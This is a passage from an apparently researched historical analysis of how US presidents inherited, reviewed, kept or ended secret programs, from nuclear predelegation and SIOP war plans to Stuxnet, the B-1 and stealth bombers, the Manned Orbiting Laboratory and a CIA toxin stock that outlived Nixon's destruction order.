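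The three men discussed how this would work if a surprise emergency came while Kennedy was at the Capitol for the inauguration. This was difficult because the outgoing and incoming leaders would be in one place and command would pass between the presidents at noon. Goodpaster did not write down what they concluded.

Eisenhower, who had granted the permission, told Kennedy about it before Kennedy took office. But it was one of many items in a briefing on emergencies, and Eisenhower also had to discuss Cuba with him that day. Goodpaster presented the benefits of the arrangement. He recorded no discussion of its dangers, and no one asking Kennedy whether he wanted to keep it.

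Eleven days later, on 30 January, the new national security advisor, McGeorge Bundy, sent Kennedy a warning. A subordinate commander who faced a substantial Soviet military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if a communications failure at either end kept him from reaching the president. Office of the Historian's *White House and Interdepartmental Coordination* gives the subject of Bundy's memorandum as "Policies previously approved in NSC which need review", meaning the National Security Council. Goodpaster had praised the same arrangement, but Bundy pointed out that the president might lose control of a war.

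### What Kennedy changed

By then the armed forces also held most of the weapons. Truman and Eisenhower had transferred more and more of the stockpile from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission to the military. In 1961, Belk forwarded a short history of these transfers in *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*. The last transfer left less than 10 percent of the stockpile under civilian control, so a commander with permission to use nuclear weapons would not have needed to ask civilians for them.

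Kennedy focused on making sure he could give orders himself. In January 1962 his naval aide, Captain Tazewell Shepard, prepared questions for a meeting with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Lyman Lemnitzer. As summarized in the National Security Archive's *Bill Clinton-Boris Yeltsin Discussions of the Nuclear Football* (2018), Shepard asked whether the president could order an emergency strike on his own, before talking to the defense secretary or the Joint Chiefs. He also asked what words the president should use when he telephoned the Pentagon's war room, and how the duty officer there could be sure who was calling. After a year in office, Kennedy's staff still could not answer these questions from the documents they had inherited. After the meeting, Bundy arranged unannounced drills because "occasional practice has become a necessity".

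Kennedy also ordered locks for the weapons, called permissive links and later permissive action links, which prevent a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists a June 1962 directive on links for weapons in NATO, a March 1963 directive that gave the project the highest national priority, and an August 1963 memorandum on a link for the Minuteman missile. On 13 November 1963, nine days before his death, Kennedy approved procedures for writing nuclear safety rules and asked for a summary of the procedures for the links, according to The President and the Bomb's *November 13, 1963* (2018). The locks protect well against a thief or a rogue officer, but they restrain a commander who has advance permission only if someone else holds the code.

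Kennedy had less success with the written policy behind these arrangements. In February 1961 he ordered a revision of Eisenhower's paper on basic national security policy. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara reportedly lost interest because finishing it would have taken six to eight weeks of argument among his own officials. The State Department carried on alone and produced drafts of 85, 193 and 285 pages, but Kennedy never formally adopted any of them. In January 1963 he rescinded Eisenhower's paper without replacing it. Officials were to look for current policy in the major statements of the president and his cabinet.

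Kennedy never replaced the instructions to commanders. The National Security Archive says he "tacitly reaffirmed" them. His reasons are unclear. He may have thought the Berlin crisis of 1961 was a bad time to leave commanders without instructions, and he may have believed that the new locks and drills were reducing the risk.

### What Johnson still had in force

Johnson knew very little about these arrangements when he became president. Kennedy's military aides had sent him a satchel of his own early in the administration, but he had it returned (Burr 2025, *Presidents and the 'Nuclear Football'*). General Chester Clifton, a military aide, briefed Johnson on the satchel's contents during the flight back from Dallas.

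The Joint Chiefs brought Johnson an updated version of the instructions, now code-named Furtherance, on 4 March 1964. Clifton wrote in his notes of the meeting that if commanders could not reach the president they should turn to the vice president, and if there was no vice president, "then the power is in McNamara's hands". There was no vice president at the time, and by law the speaker of the House came next, so in an emergency the speaker and McNamara might each have had a claim to give the order. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr 2012) suggests that the officials were following the military chain of command, which ran from the president to the secretary of defense.

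Johnson approved the instructions on 26 March. He understood them to be "basically the same" as those Eisenhower had approved and Kennedy had continued. Bundy set out their contents six months later in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964).

| Emergency | Did the commander have to try to reach the president? | What he could do |
|---|---|---|
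| Nuclear attack on the US from air or space | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Use nuclear weapons against the attackers |
| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Use nuclear weapons against military targets in the air or at sea |
| Retaliation for a nuclear attack on the US | Yes, by every effort | Attack the Soviet Union |
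| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Yes, by every effort that did not endanger his command | Attack the hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

Commanders had the most freedom to use weapons that would explode high in the air or at sea. Bundy traced this to Eisenhower's belief that the decision was much less serious when only military forces would suffer. The ban on striking Soviet territory in the last case was meant to keep a battle in Germany from automatically becoming a world war. It would have worked only if Soviet leaders had also held back, but they publicly rejected the idea of a limited nuclear war.

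Bundy wrote the summary during an election campaign. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, had talked publicly about commanders' authority to use nuclear weapons, and Johnson had denied that they had any. On 22 September Bundy advised Johnson to make a statement in case Eisenhower, who knew the truth, accused him of deception. Johnson did not correct the record. Voters therefore chose between the two candidates partly on their attitudes to nuclear weapons, without knowing that Goldwater was right about the existing orders.

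The instructions stayed in force until the last months of Johnson's presidency. On 14 October 1968, Secretary of Defense Clark Clifford recommended three major changes, according to the White House's *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968). The existing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing during an attack. Clifford wanted to allow a limited response, since the attack might be small or accidental. He also wanted commanders to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons, and to receive two documents instead of one. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, said of the old instructions, "This was dangerous." The Joint Chiefs agreed to the changes.

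Burr concludes that the old orders required a full nuclear strike even after a conventional attack. This is hard to reconcile with Bundy's summary, which ruled out attacking the Soviet Union in reply to an assault on American forces abroad and did not mention China. Either the instructions changed after 1964 or one of the accounts is too simple. Censors have removed most of the 1964 version, so we cannot tell which.

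Johnson approved the new instructions on 15 October, three weeks before the election, and the commanders received their briefing on 4 November, the day before the vote. He had good reason to make the change himself rather than leave it to his successor, because it made an accidental war less likely and a new president could reverse it at once. His staff apparently gave the papers to Kissinger during the transition, but Burr found no evidence showing whether Nixon kept or changed the policy.

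### Retaliation without a president

The argument for predelegation is that if only the president can order retaliation, an enemy who destroys Washington first might escape retaliation, and an enemy who believes this has a reason to strike. The problem became more urgent in the late 1950s, when Soviet long-range missiles cut the time between warning and impact. Clifford told Johnson that the purpose of the instructions was "to prevent a breakdown in the chain of command".

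Secrecy weakened this argument. Advance permission would have made retaliation more likely, but it could deter Soviet leaders only if they knew or guessed that it existed. Eisenhower hid it from almost everyone, and the first published reference to it seems to date from the early 1980s.

The main danger was that a commander would use nuclear weapons by mistake. If he could not reach the president, he might have only minutes to decide whether the cause was a technical fault, a storm or the destruction of Washington. Eisenhower saw this risk and tried to word the instructions so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He also trusted the small group of commanders who held it. However carefully the instructions were worded, a commander could still misjudge why he had lost contact. The permission ended when contact returned, but he might already have used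 the weapons by then.

These arguments are much stronger for a large nuclear attack on American cities than for an assault on American troops in Germany. After the nuclear attack, a commander would have little doubt that a war had begun, and waiting for orders from a dead president would be pointless. During an assault in Germany, the president would probably be alive in Washington, and the commander would more likely face a bad connection or a lack of time. Johnson removed the part of Eisenhower's policy that was hardest to defend when he ended the nuclear response to a conventional attack.

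A president can also reduce the need for predelegation by making sure that commanders can reach a lawful successor. Eisenhower assigned a military aide to Nixon for this purpose. The practice lapsed under Kennedy, and vice presidents have regularly had their own satchel only since Jimmy Carter gave one to Walter Mondale. It is not publicly known whether any form of predelegation survives. Officials withheld some passages when they released Eisenhower's instructions in 2001, apparently because the Defense Department objected that the text related to war plans still in effect.

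### The war plan of December 1960

In the late 1950s, each major American command had its own plans for nuclear strikes, and the commands often aimed at the same targets. Eisenhower's administration combined these plans into the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP. In late 1958, Eisenhower asked for a study of which targets would best deter the Soviet Union, and in February 1960 he chose a mixture of military sites and cities. A staff under General Thomas Power, the head of the Strategic Air Command, then wrote the first version, SIOP-62, named for the fiscal year 1962. The Joint Chiefs and the secretary of defense approved it on 2 December 1960, during the transition to Kennedy, and it took effect on 15 April 1961.

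According to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plans A "Hazard to Ourselves"* (2004), the plan would have delivered more than 3,200 nuclear weapons to 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries if the United States struck first at full strength. The planners demanded such a high certainty of destruction that they would have assigned three 80-kiloton bombs to a city like Nagasaki, which a single bomb of about 22 kilotons had devastated in 1945. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) estimates that U.S. war plans would have killed 108 million Soviets, 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Poles.

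The plan had critics within the administration that produced it. Eisenhower reportedly said that it "frighten[ed] the devil out of me". His science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, and Army and Navy leaders thought it excessive, partly because the fallout could harm American troops and friendly populations. General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, objected that it called for attacking China even if China had taken no part in the war. Power still wanted to keep the existing guidance. Eisenhower let the plan go forward despite his alarm and left his successor to deal with it.

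Kennedy learned about the likely results of a nuclear war before he heard the plan itself. On 20 July 1961 a secret committee briefed him on an imaginary Soviet surprise attack and the American reply. It estimated that the attack would kill between 48 and 71 million Americans outright, and that within a month 67 million people would be dead in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China. According to The American Prospect (1994), Kennedy asked how long citizens would have to stay in shelters and ordered those present not to reveal even the subject of the meeting. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) reports that he said to Secretary of State Dean Rusk, "And we call ourselves the human race," possibly after this meeting.

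Kennedy received his briefing on SIOP-62 on 13 September 1961, when he had been president for 236 days and the plan had been in force for five months. The text survives as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961). It describes 14 options, but these differed mainly in how many hours the forces had to prepare, and therefore in how many weapons they could launch. The first option would immediately send 1,004 bombers and missiles with 1,685 weapons, and the last would send 2,244 with 3,267.

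The president could withhold strikes on most targets in Eastern Europe, and in principle he could order the military not to attack cities directly. But the briefing warned that carrying out only part of the plan involved "grave risks", because it was "designed for execution as a whole". Later bombers relied on earlier ones to destroy the defenses along their route, and the staff had no quick way to rework the plan after the order went out. The briefing also argued that sparing cities would make little difference, because so many military targets were close to them that many millions of people would die anyway.

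Kennedy and McNamara objected to this inflexibility. A clash over Berlin might have left Kennedy to choose between giving way and launching the entire attack. A week before the briefing, Carl Kaysen, an economist on Bundy's staff, had proposed an alternative. The National Security Archive's *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) describes it as a small surprise attack on the Soviet forces that could reach the United States. It would still have been a first strike, but a much less destructive one than SIOP-62.

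### Knowing about an order and replacing it

The replacement, SIOP-63, took eight months to prepare after the Joint Chiefs issued new guidance. The work was slow because planners had to choose aiming points, assign weapons to them, chart a route for each bomber and missile, and then time every arrival so that one American weapon did not destroy another (Burr 2007, *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*). The new plan took effect on 1 August 1962, more than 18 months after Kennedy's inauguration. (The Office of the Historian's summary says June, but the later date fits the other accounts better.) Kennedy received a briefing on it on 14 September, a year and a day after his first.

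SIOP-63 had five main attack options, two for striking first on warning of a Soviet attack and three for responding to one. Some options avoided cities, but the guidance still called for a 90 percent chance of severe damage to nuclear sites, and for significant damage to 70 percent of the floor space in the 100 largest Soviet and Chinese cities. The planners assigned about 80 weapons to greater Moscow. They also doubted that the new options would remain usable once a war started. A selective attack depends on the president being able to keep giving orders, and the communications were so vulnerable that commanders might have had to improvise under the advance permission Kennedy had left in place.

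Nixon learned about the war plan much earlier in his presidency than Kennedy had. Burr (2005), in *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People*, dates Nixon's briefing to 27 January 1969, a week after he took office. He was the first president to ask the Pentagon directly for smaller strike options. He issued a formal directive in January 1974, but the options became available only in the late 1970s and early 1980s, under his successors.

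Being briefed early on an inherited policy therefore did not give a president a replacement for it. No president could just cancel SIOP-62, because the armed forces would then have had no coordinated plan, and the staff best able to write a new one had written the old one. Eisenhower's instructions to commanders were far shorter, and Kennedy could have revoked them with a one-sentence order on his first day in office. But he would then have needed another way to decide who could order retaliation if he was dead, and Eisenhower's instructions were still in force when Kennedy was assassinated.

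## Keeping, changing or ending an inherited program

A new president who knows about a secret program can keep it, change it or end it. Most inherited programs on the public record survived, at least at first. Nobody outside the government can say how typical this is, because the public knows only about programs that leaked or that officials later declassified. A small program that a president quietly ended in his first month may have left no public record.

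### How a review works

Presidents have reviewed inherited programs in different ways, but the documented reviews share some steps. The department that runs the program writes a paper with options and costs. Other officials with access, such as the budget director or the national security advisor's staff, comment on it or write their own. The president then hears from senior officials and decides.

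Several things favor keeping an inherited program. Congress has usually approved the current year's funding, and contractors have already hired people and bought materials. Stopping also costs money. Pentagon officials estimated in June 1969 that ending one program completely would cost another $97 million in the next fiscal year.

Few outsiders know enough about a secret program to propose a better alternative. In 1985 the Air Force's General Lawrence Skantze opposed making the stealth bomber's total cost public, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gains and Gaps in Strategic Forces*. Critics who don't know what a program costs can hardly show that the money would do more good elsewhere. Most of the people who do know are running the program, and many are holdovers who will explain the options to a new president whose own appointees are still learning their jobs.

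A president may also fear being blamed for ending a program. If an enemy then does what the program was supposed to prevent, people who know about the program can tell Congress or reporters that he ended it. He is less likely to be blamed for keeping a program that turns out to be useless, because few people will ever find out.

Money already spent and fear of blame also help ordinary weapons programs survive. Secrecy mainly adds to insiders' influence, because fewer people can argue with them.

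### Cyberattacks on Iran

In 2006 George W. Bush's administration began a secret program, code-named Olympic Games, to damage Natanz, the underground plant where Iran enriched uranium. Enriched uranium can fuel a reactor or, at higher purity, a bomb. The fullest account is Sanger (2012), *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, in The New York Times. The NSA and an Israeli military unit wrote code that sped up and slowed down the plant's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, until they broke. Meanwhile it sent normal readings to the control room. American laboratories tested the code on centrifuges of the same design, which Libya had handed over when it gave up its own nuclear program.

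The first Olympic Games attacks, in 2008, were small and had done no large-scale damage by the time Bush left office. Bush's staff had prepared foreign policy memoranda for the next administration, but Bush raised Olympic Games with Obama in person. Days before the inauguration, he urged Obama to preserve it and another secret program, the drone campaign in Pakistan, and Obama kept both.

Obama closely oversaw Olympic Games after inheriting it. The people who designed the attacks met him in the White House Situation Room with a huge fold-out diagram of Iran's nuclear plants, which they called the "horse blanket". Every few weeks he heard how the attacks were going and authorized the next step, which was sometimes riskier than anything tried before.

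In the summer of 2010 the code escaped from Natanz and spread across the internet, and security researchers named it Stuxnet. Obama heard the news from CIA director Leon Panetta, his deputy Michael Morell, and General James Cartwright, who had helped propose the program to Bush. One of them said that the Israelis had probably modified the code, and that he did not know whether Americans had taken part. Obama asked, "Should we shut this thing down?" His advisers told him that it was unclear how much the Iranians knew and offered evidence that the code was still causing havoc, and he let the attacks continue.

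According to Sanger, newer versions of the code disabled nearly 1,000 of Iran's 5,000 working centrifuges within weeks, but the timing is doubtful. A December 2010 report by the Institute for Science and International Security, reprinted in a legal case study by D'Ascanio (2015), found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, months before the code escaped. Iran may have lost two large groups of machines. But if both accounts describe the same loss, it happened before Obama asked his question and is not evidence that he was right to continue. This type of centrifuge often broke, but the institute found more breakage than it expected. It called Stuxnet a reasonable but not certain explanation, because it did not know every part of the attack sequences or how the plant's control system might have responded to them.

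Officials also disagreed about the program's overall effect. The Obama administration estimated that it had delayed Iran's nuclear effort by 18 months to two years. Skeptics inside and outside the government pointed out that Iran's enrichment had steadily recovered.

Security researchers could analyze the code, so there is good evidence of what it was built to do. Accounts of the conversations between Bush, Obama and their advisers depend on what officials told Sanger anonymously. Many of these officials had taken part in the program and had reason to describe it as careful and successful.

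Obama had strong reasons to continue the program that were unrelated to pressure from its staff. He thought that if the attacks failed, sanctions and diplomacy would not have time to work and Israel might bomb Iran. The United States had brought Israel into the program partly to dissuade it from bombing, so ending the program would have removed one means of restraining Israel.

### Sabotage of North Korean missiles

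Obama left Donald Trump a program whose results were even harder to judge. In March 2017, The New York Times article *Trump inherits a secret cyberwar against North Korean missile program* reported that Obama had ordered the Pentagon in early 2014 to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile tests. He had concluded that traditional missile defense was not protecting the country. The United States had spent $300 billion on it since Eisenhower's time, but the interceptors in Alaska and California failed in 56 percent of their flight tests.

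Bush had already accelerated efforts to slip faulty parts into North Korea's missile supply chain, so Trump was at least the third president to oversee some form of this sabotage.

After Obama's order, many North Korean missiles exploded or veered off course. The Musudan, an intermediate-range missile, failed in 88 percent of its flight tests. Supporters of the program thought it had set back North Korea's ability to threaten American cities by several years. Other experts suspected that manufacturing errors, disgruntled insiders and incompetence had caused the failures. They also pointed out that three medium-range launches had succeeded in the previous eight months.

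Settling the argument would require knowing how often the missiles would have failed without any attacks. North Korea's earlier missiles had failed surprisingly rarely, which makes the sudden run of failures look suspicious. But those missiles closely copied Soviet designs, while the newer ones used engines and designs that North Korea had little experience with, and new rockets often fail. An 88 percent failure rate could also mean seven failures in eight launches, which is too few launches to reveal much. Trump could have paused the attacks to see whether the failures stopped, but this would have given North Korea a chance to perfect the missile. A sabotage program can therefore continue for years without anyone showing that it works.

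Trump's national security deputies had discussed North Korea twice in the Situation Room by the time the story appeared. Their options included escalating the sabotage, negotiating a freeze, pressing China to cut off trade, striking the launch sites, and returning American nuclear weapons to South Korea. Some experts worried that attacks on North Korea's launch systems would encourage Russia and China to attack American ones in the same way.

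What Trump decided about the sabotage is not publicly known. The law professor Waxman (2017) noted in *Cyber-Ops and North Korean Missile Systems* that the government had not acknowledged the operations, and their effect on the missiles remained unclear. In July 2017, four months after the article, North Korea flew its first intercontinental missile. This counts against the more optimistic claims about delay, though the sabotage may have slowed the work before then.

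### The B-1 bomber and stealth

Jimmy Carter inherited two ways of getting bombers past Soviet air defenses. One was the B-1, a publicly known bomber that was designed to fly in low and was ready for production. The other was stealth, a secret group of technologies that make an aircraft very hard for radar to detect, which was still a small research effort in 1977.

The Ford administration planned to build 244 B-1s but left Carter a real choice about whether to proceed. Before Ford left office, the Air Force signed production contracts that capped the government's obligations at $87 million a month until 1 February 1977. That cap came from Congress, which had been reluctant to commit itself before the new president decided. According to a statement by Air Force Secretary Thomas Reed, the contracts also allowed the Air Force to limit its total liability month by month through June. The factory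 could start work while Carter studied the question, and he knew roughly how much each month of review would cost.

According to Time's *Carter's Big Decision*, Carter had told his party's platform committee that the B-1 "would be wasteful of taxpayers' dollars", but after the election he put that promise aside and kept the 30 June decision date that Ford's administration had set. In *FY 1978 Budget Revisions*, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown recommended, as an interim step, cutting the next year's order from eight aircraft to five, which would save $280 million.

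Time reported that Brown had at first leaned toward the B-1. Carter also had an analysis from outside the Pentagon. His national security advisor, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told him in *An Analysis of Your Upcoming Decision on Production of the B–1* that a member of Brzezinski's staff had been investigating the question for several months. On 30 June 1977, his 161st day in office, Carter canceled production. He said that cruise missiles, small pilotless aircraft that an ordinary bomber can launch from a distance, had made the B-1 unnecessary. The Pentagon kept flying the four prototypes as insurance.

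Carter knew something about stealth when he canceled the B-1. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Tale of Two Bombers* (2006) says that officials told him after his election about a secret project that would lead to the B-2 bomber. Brown said in a 1980 Department of Defense statement that the stealth bomber "was not a factor" in the cancellation and was "not yet in design" at the time. His denial is fairly credible because Carter was running for reelection and a secret replacement would have been an excellent excuse. Carter may have heard about the technology before anyone had designed a bomber around it.

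The administration then expanded the stealth program, whose annual budget in 1980 was 100 times its 1977 level, according to William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research. Congress and the newspapers had argued about the B-1 for years, but very few people outside the stealth program could argue about its growth.

### Stealth in the 1980 campaign

By 1980 Congress wanted a new bomber regardless of Carter's views, and it passed a law directing the Pentagon to develop one for deployment by 1987. While Congress debated the law, Perry raised the number of its members and officials who knew about stealth to more than 100, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Invisible Airplane Issue* (1980). Some in Congress suspected that he was trying to stop them from ordering a conventional bomber.

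Details soon appeared in the press. On 22 August, ten weeks before the election, Brown confirmed that stealth existed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Harold Brown's "Invisible" Aircraft* (2006) reprints his explanation that, after the leaks, it was no longer "appropriate or credible" to deny it. He also said that the technology allowed the United States to build aircraft that existing air defenses could not successfully intercept.

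Ronald Reagan, the Republican candidate, accused the administration of giving Moscow a ten-year head start on finding a defense. His adviser William Van Cleave said it was fair to ask who had started the leaks, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Stealth' plane*. Brown replied that nobody had disclosed information that could compromise the project.

According to the 2006 account of the two bombers, the Pentagon almost certainly did not give away secrets to help Carter, since the leaks came before Brown's announcement. But the first leaks, according to the same account, seem to have come from the White House. If so, Brown may have been honest about why he confirmed the program, and someone else may have leaked it for political reasons.

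The disclosure gave Reagan a publicly known alternative to the B-1, the bomber he had campaigned for. His administration added $2.4 billion to the defense budget for a new bomber before deciding which one to buy, according to the Congressional Research Service (1981). Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger then spent about six months hearing the arguments. Most of his scientific advisers preferred the stealth bomber, as did Brown, whom Weinberger consulted even though Reagan had attacked Brown during the campaign. The Air Force's leaders wanted the B-1 because they could have it sooner.

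In an address on 2 October 1981, day 255 of his presidency, Reagan announced that he would build about 100 B-1s and develop a stealth bomber for the 1990s (Reagan Library, 1981). The new version of the B-1 had a tenth of the original's radar signature. By 1984 the 100 aircraft were expected to cost $28.3 billion, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Strategic B1 bomber unveiled by U.S*.

Weinberger had been right to doubt that stealth would arrive quickly. The B-1 was ready for operations in October 1986, but the first stealth bomber did not reach its base until December 1993. The administration had planned to buy 132 stealth bombers, but the Cold War ended and the Air Force received only 21. Reagan had kept both aircraft rather than reject either, which was very expensive. He could restart the B-1 fairly easily because Carter had kept the prototypes flying.

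### The end of the Manned Orbiting Laboratory

Richard Nixon's decision to end the Manned Orbiting Laboratory (MOL) is much better documented. *The Dorian Files Revealed* (2015), a collection from the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, includes Carl Berger's official history of the project.

Lyndon Johnson approved the Manned Orbiting Laboratory (MOL) in August 1965. The government told the public that two military astronauts would live in orbit for a month at a time to test what people could usefully do there. Their secret task was to photograph Soviet and Chinese weapons with a camera that could show details about four inches across. By mid-1969 the Air Force had spent $1.3 billion, the expected total cost had doubled to about $3 billion, and the first crewed flight had slipped from 1969 to 1972.

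Johnson's last budget included $576 million for the next year of the Manned Orbiting Laboratory (MOL). Shortly before Nixon's inauguration, Johnson's secretary of defense gave MOL a second mission, which is still secret.

Officials held over from the previous administration argued both for and against MOL. Ivan Selin, a Pentagon analyst, told the new deputy secretary of defense, David Packard, that MOL's photographs were not very significant or that there were far cheaper ways to get them. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, then helped arrange a longer briefing in February in favor of the project. Packard was fairly impressed, and on 6 March he approved a reduced program of four crewed flights.

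The most important opponent was another holdover, CIA director Richard Helms. The Space Review's *All alone in the night* reports that at a briefing on the camera, Helms slipped Vice President Hubert Humphrey a note suggesting he ask "Why four inches?", but Humphrey never did. In 1969 Nixon's budget director, Robert Mayo, used CIA information to argue similarly that Gambit-3, an uncrewed satellite, was already taking photographs that were nearly as useful. Each Gambit-3 mission cost $23 million, compared with about $150 million for MOL.

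The Pentagon answered that sharper photographs would reveal two to three years sooner how foreign weapons performed, and would help check whether the Soviet Union was obeying an arms treaty. Nixon received Mayo's argument and this reply in one paper, so he could compare them directly.

Nixon first decided, on 9 April, to cut MOL's budget to $360 million and cancel Hexagon, a CIA satellite that would photograph very large areas. According to Day's *The hour of the wolf*, Helms persuaded him to wait. Helms and Packard argued that Hexagon was essential for monitoring a treaty, because MOL would photograph such small areas that it could miss a missile site a few miles away. On 21 April Mayo advised Nixon to look again at keeping Hexagon and canceling MOL instead, which would save about as much money.

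The project's supporters made their last appeal at the White House on 17 May. Air Force Secretary Robert Seamans told Nixon that losing MOL would be a "bitter pill" and offered to find $250 million elsewhere in his budget. Nixon sided with Mayo. Packard announced the cancellation on 10 June, Nixon's 141st day in office. The project had never launched a crew, and had cost $1.54 billion by one official count and $1.56 billion by another, in the National Reconnaissance Office's *History of MOL*.

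The announcement was not the whole truth. The Department of the Air Force's *MOL Decision*, a set of papers from 5 and 6 June, compared three choices:

| Choice | Remaining one-time cost |
|---|---|
| Continue with astronauts | $1,295 million |
| Put the camera in a satellite without a crew | $845–1,045 million |
| Stop everything | $97 million |

Officials chose the satellite without a crew. On 9 June, in letters released by the Department of Defense, Packard told the chairmen of four congressional committees that the public would hear the entire program was over while work on the camera continued in secret. An earlier draft had also asked the chairmen not to probe "too deeply" into the project's experiments, but Packard left this request out. Day reports that nobody built the new satellite, so the secret part later ended too.

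MOL's secrecy had in some ways made it harder to defend. A former Pentagon official, Robert Benson, attacked the project in print as "a carbon copy" of what NASA was doing. The criticism was reasonable based on the cover story, and the Air Force could not answer it in public without revealing the camera. In March a sympathetic congressman, Durward Hall, had warned that people who did not know the project's real purpose might judge it unfavorably.

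MOL was also easier to cancel than many secret programs. It had not yet flown, and the war in Vietnam was using up the defense budget. Most importantly, the CIA knew MOL's secrets and had its own satellite to protect. By contrast, everyone who could explain the bomb to Truman in 1945 was helping to build or use it.

### Agreement or weak control?

John Rizzo, a CIA lawyer for 34 years, took part in the transition briefings for Obama's team. He said in Frontline's *Top CIA Official* (2011) that the new administration "changed virtually nothing" in the agency's existing programs and operations, apart from ending its harsh interrogation of prisoners. The new team "reviewed and endorsed" the authority that Bush had granted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it stayed in force.

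Rizzo was in a good position to know, but he was talking only about the CIA, and he was not neutral. He had withdrawn as a nominee for CIA general counsel because of the controversy over his role in the interrogation policy, and continuity under Obama made the rest of the agency's record look better.

Such continuity could mean that presidents have little control over secret programs, or that they looked at the programs and agreed with them. The known decisions provide some evidence for choosing between these explanations.

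| Program | New president's decision | Days after inauguration |
|---|---|---|
| MOL | Nixon ended it publicly but kept the camera | 141 |
| B-1 | Carter canceled production | 161 |
| B-1 and stealth bomber | Reagan built both | 255 |
| CIA interrogation | Obama ended it | 2 |
| Olympic Games | Obama kept and expanded it | Continued from the first day |
| North Korean missile sabotage | Trump's decision is not public | Unknown |

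Nixon overruled his Air Force secretary, and Carter disappointed the Air Force. On 22 January 2009 Obama ordered interrogators to use only the methods in the Army's field manual. These cases suggest that a president who wants to end a program usually can, although some programs have continued after a president ordered them stopped. Obama also seems to have had real control over Olympic Games, since he regularly made decisions about it. Rizzo remembered Obama's advisers signaling "fairly early on" that they would be as tough as Bush's, which also supports the idea that programs continue because the new administration agrees with them.

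The presidents who acted most independently were dealing with programs they had heard about before their briefings. The B-1 was a campaign issue in 1976 and again in 1980. Bush publicly confirmed the CIA's secret prisons in 2006, so Obama could form a view on interrogation while still a senator. But he initially had to judge Olympic Games from what Bush and the program's designers told him, and Sanger mentions no adviser who argued for stopping it. Obama may well have agreed with the program, but he may also have heard only one side. If so, he controlled what the program did but had much less control over which alternatives he considered.

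## Checking that orders reach the program

A president who ends or changes a secret program still has to find out whether the people inside it have complied. The order goes first to the head of a department or agency, then down several levels to the people who hold the material or run the equipment. In a compartmented program, each level may have only one or two people with access. If one of them misreads or ignores the order, the colleagues who might notice usually aren't allowed to look. Senior officials then believe the program has ended and tell the next president so.

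This happened with a CIA store of poison that Richard Nixon had ordered destroyed. It came to light under Gerald Ford.

### The order to destroy toxins

On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American work on them to defensive research. On 14 February 1970 he extended the policy to toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. He ordered the destruction of all toxin weapons and any toxin stocks not needed for defensive research. The CIA director received the formal memoranda on both decisions.

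Starting in 1952, the CIA worked with the Army's biological laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, on poisons and devices for secret operations. One product was a tiny drill bit coated with shellfish toxin, which the U-2 pilot Gary Powers carried over the Soviet Union in 1960 in case he wanted to kill himself. The project cost about $3 million over 18 years, according to *Intelligence Activities* (1976), the record of hearings that Senator Frank Church's committee held in September 1975. Only two or three CIA officers had access to the project at any one time.

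On 20 May 1975, nine months after Ford replaced Nixon, CIA staff found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, roughly two teaspoons, in a little-used vault in an agency building. Carl Duckett, a CIA official, estimated that it could kill at least 14,000 people if swallowed, and many more if injected with the equipment in the same vault. Church said it was about a third of all the shellfish toxin ever produced.

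### How the toxin survived

Nathan Gordon, a chemist, headed the CIA branch responsible for the project. He testified that he learned of Nixon's November decision from a newspaper editorial and then asked the agency's administrative staff for a copy of the White House press release.

Two days after the toxin order, Gordon drafted a memorandum to CIA director Richard Helms for a more senior official, Thomas Karamessines, to sign. Gordon wrote that the CIA's stock was not on Fort Detrick's inventory, and that a private laboratory in Baltimore would store it for up to $75,000 a year if Helms wanted to keep it. Karamessines did not sign the memorandum, and Helms said he never saw it. By Gordon's account, his division chief, Sidney Gottlieb, decided to close the project instead of sending the memorandum.

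Gordon and his project officer then accepted the toxin from Fort Detrick and put it in the CIA vault. According to Colby (1975), in *Statement by W. E. Colby Director of Central Intelligence*, the branch chief thought destroying the toxin made no sense because it had been so difficult and expensive to isolate, especially as there would be no future source. Both officers said they had told nobody, including their immediate superior. When that superior later told the branch chief to have Fort Detrick destroy the CIA's materials, the branch chief passed the instruction on, but it no longer covered the toxin because the toxin had already left Fort Detrick.

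Gordon told the committee that he understood Nixon's announcements to cover weapons for use in war, and that he considered shellfish toxin a chemical rather than a biological agent. This defense is weak because the February order explicitly covered toxins and exempted only stocks for defensive research, and nobody did any research on the CIA's toxin in the five years it sat in the vault.

Gordon had a stronger case when he complained that he had received no clear order. Helms and Karamessines remembered giving clear instructions to destroy the stock, but Gordon testified that he never heard of any such instruction from them. The committee could not settle the matter because it found no written order inside the CIA to look for toxins or destroy them. Gordon said he would "very likely" have searched the laboratory if the director had ordered him to. Nobody can test that claim, but an order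 naming the CIA's own buildings would have been much harder to interpret narrowly.

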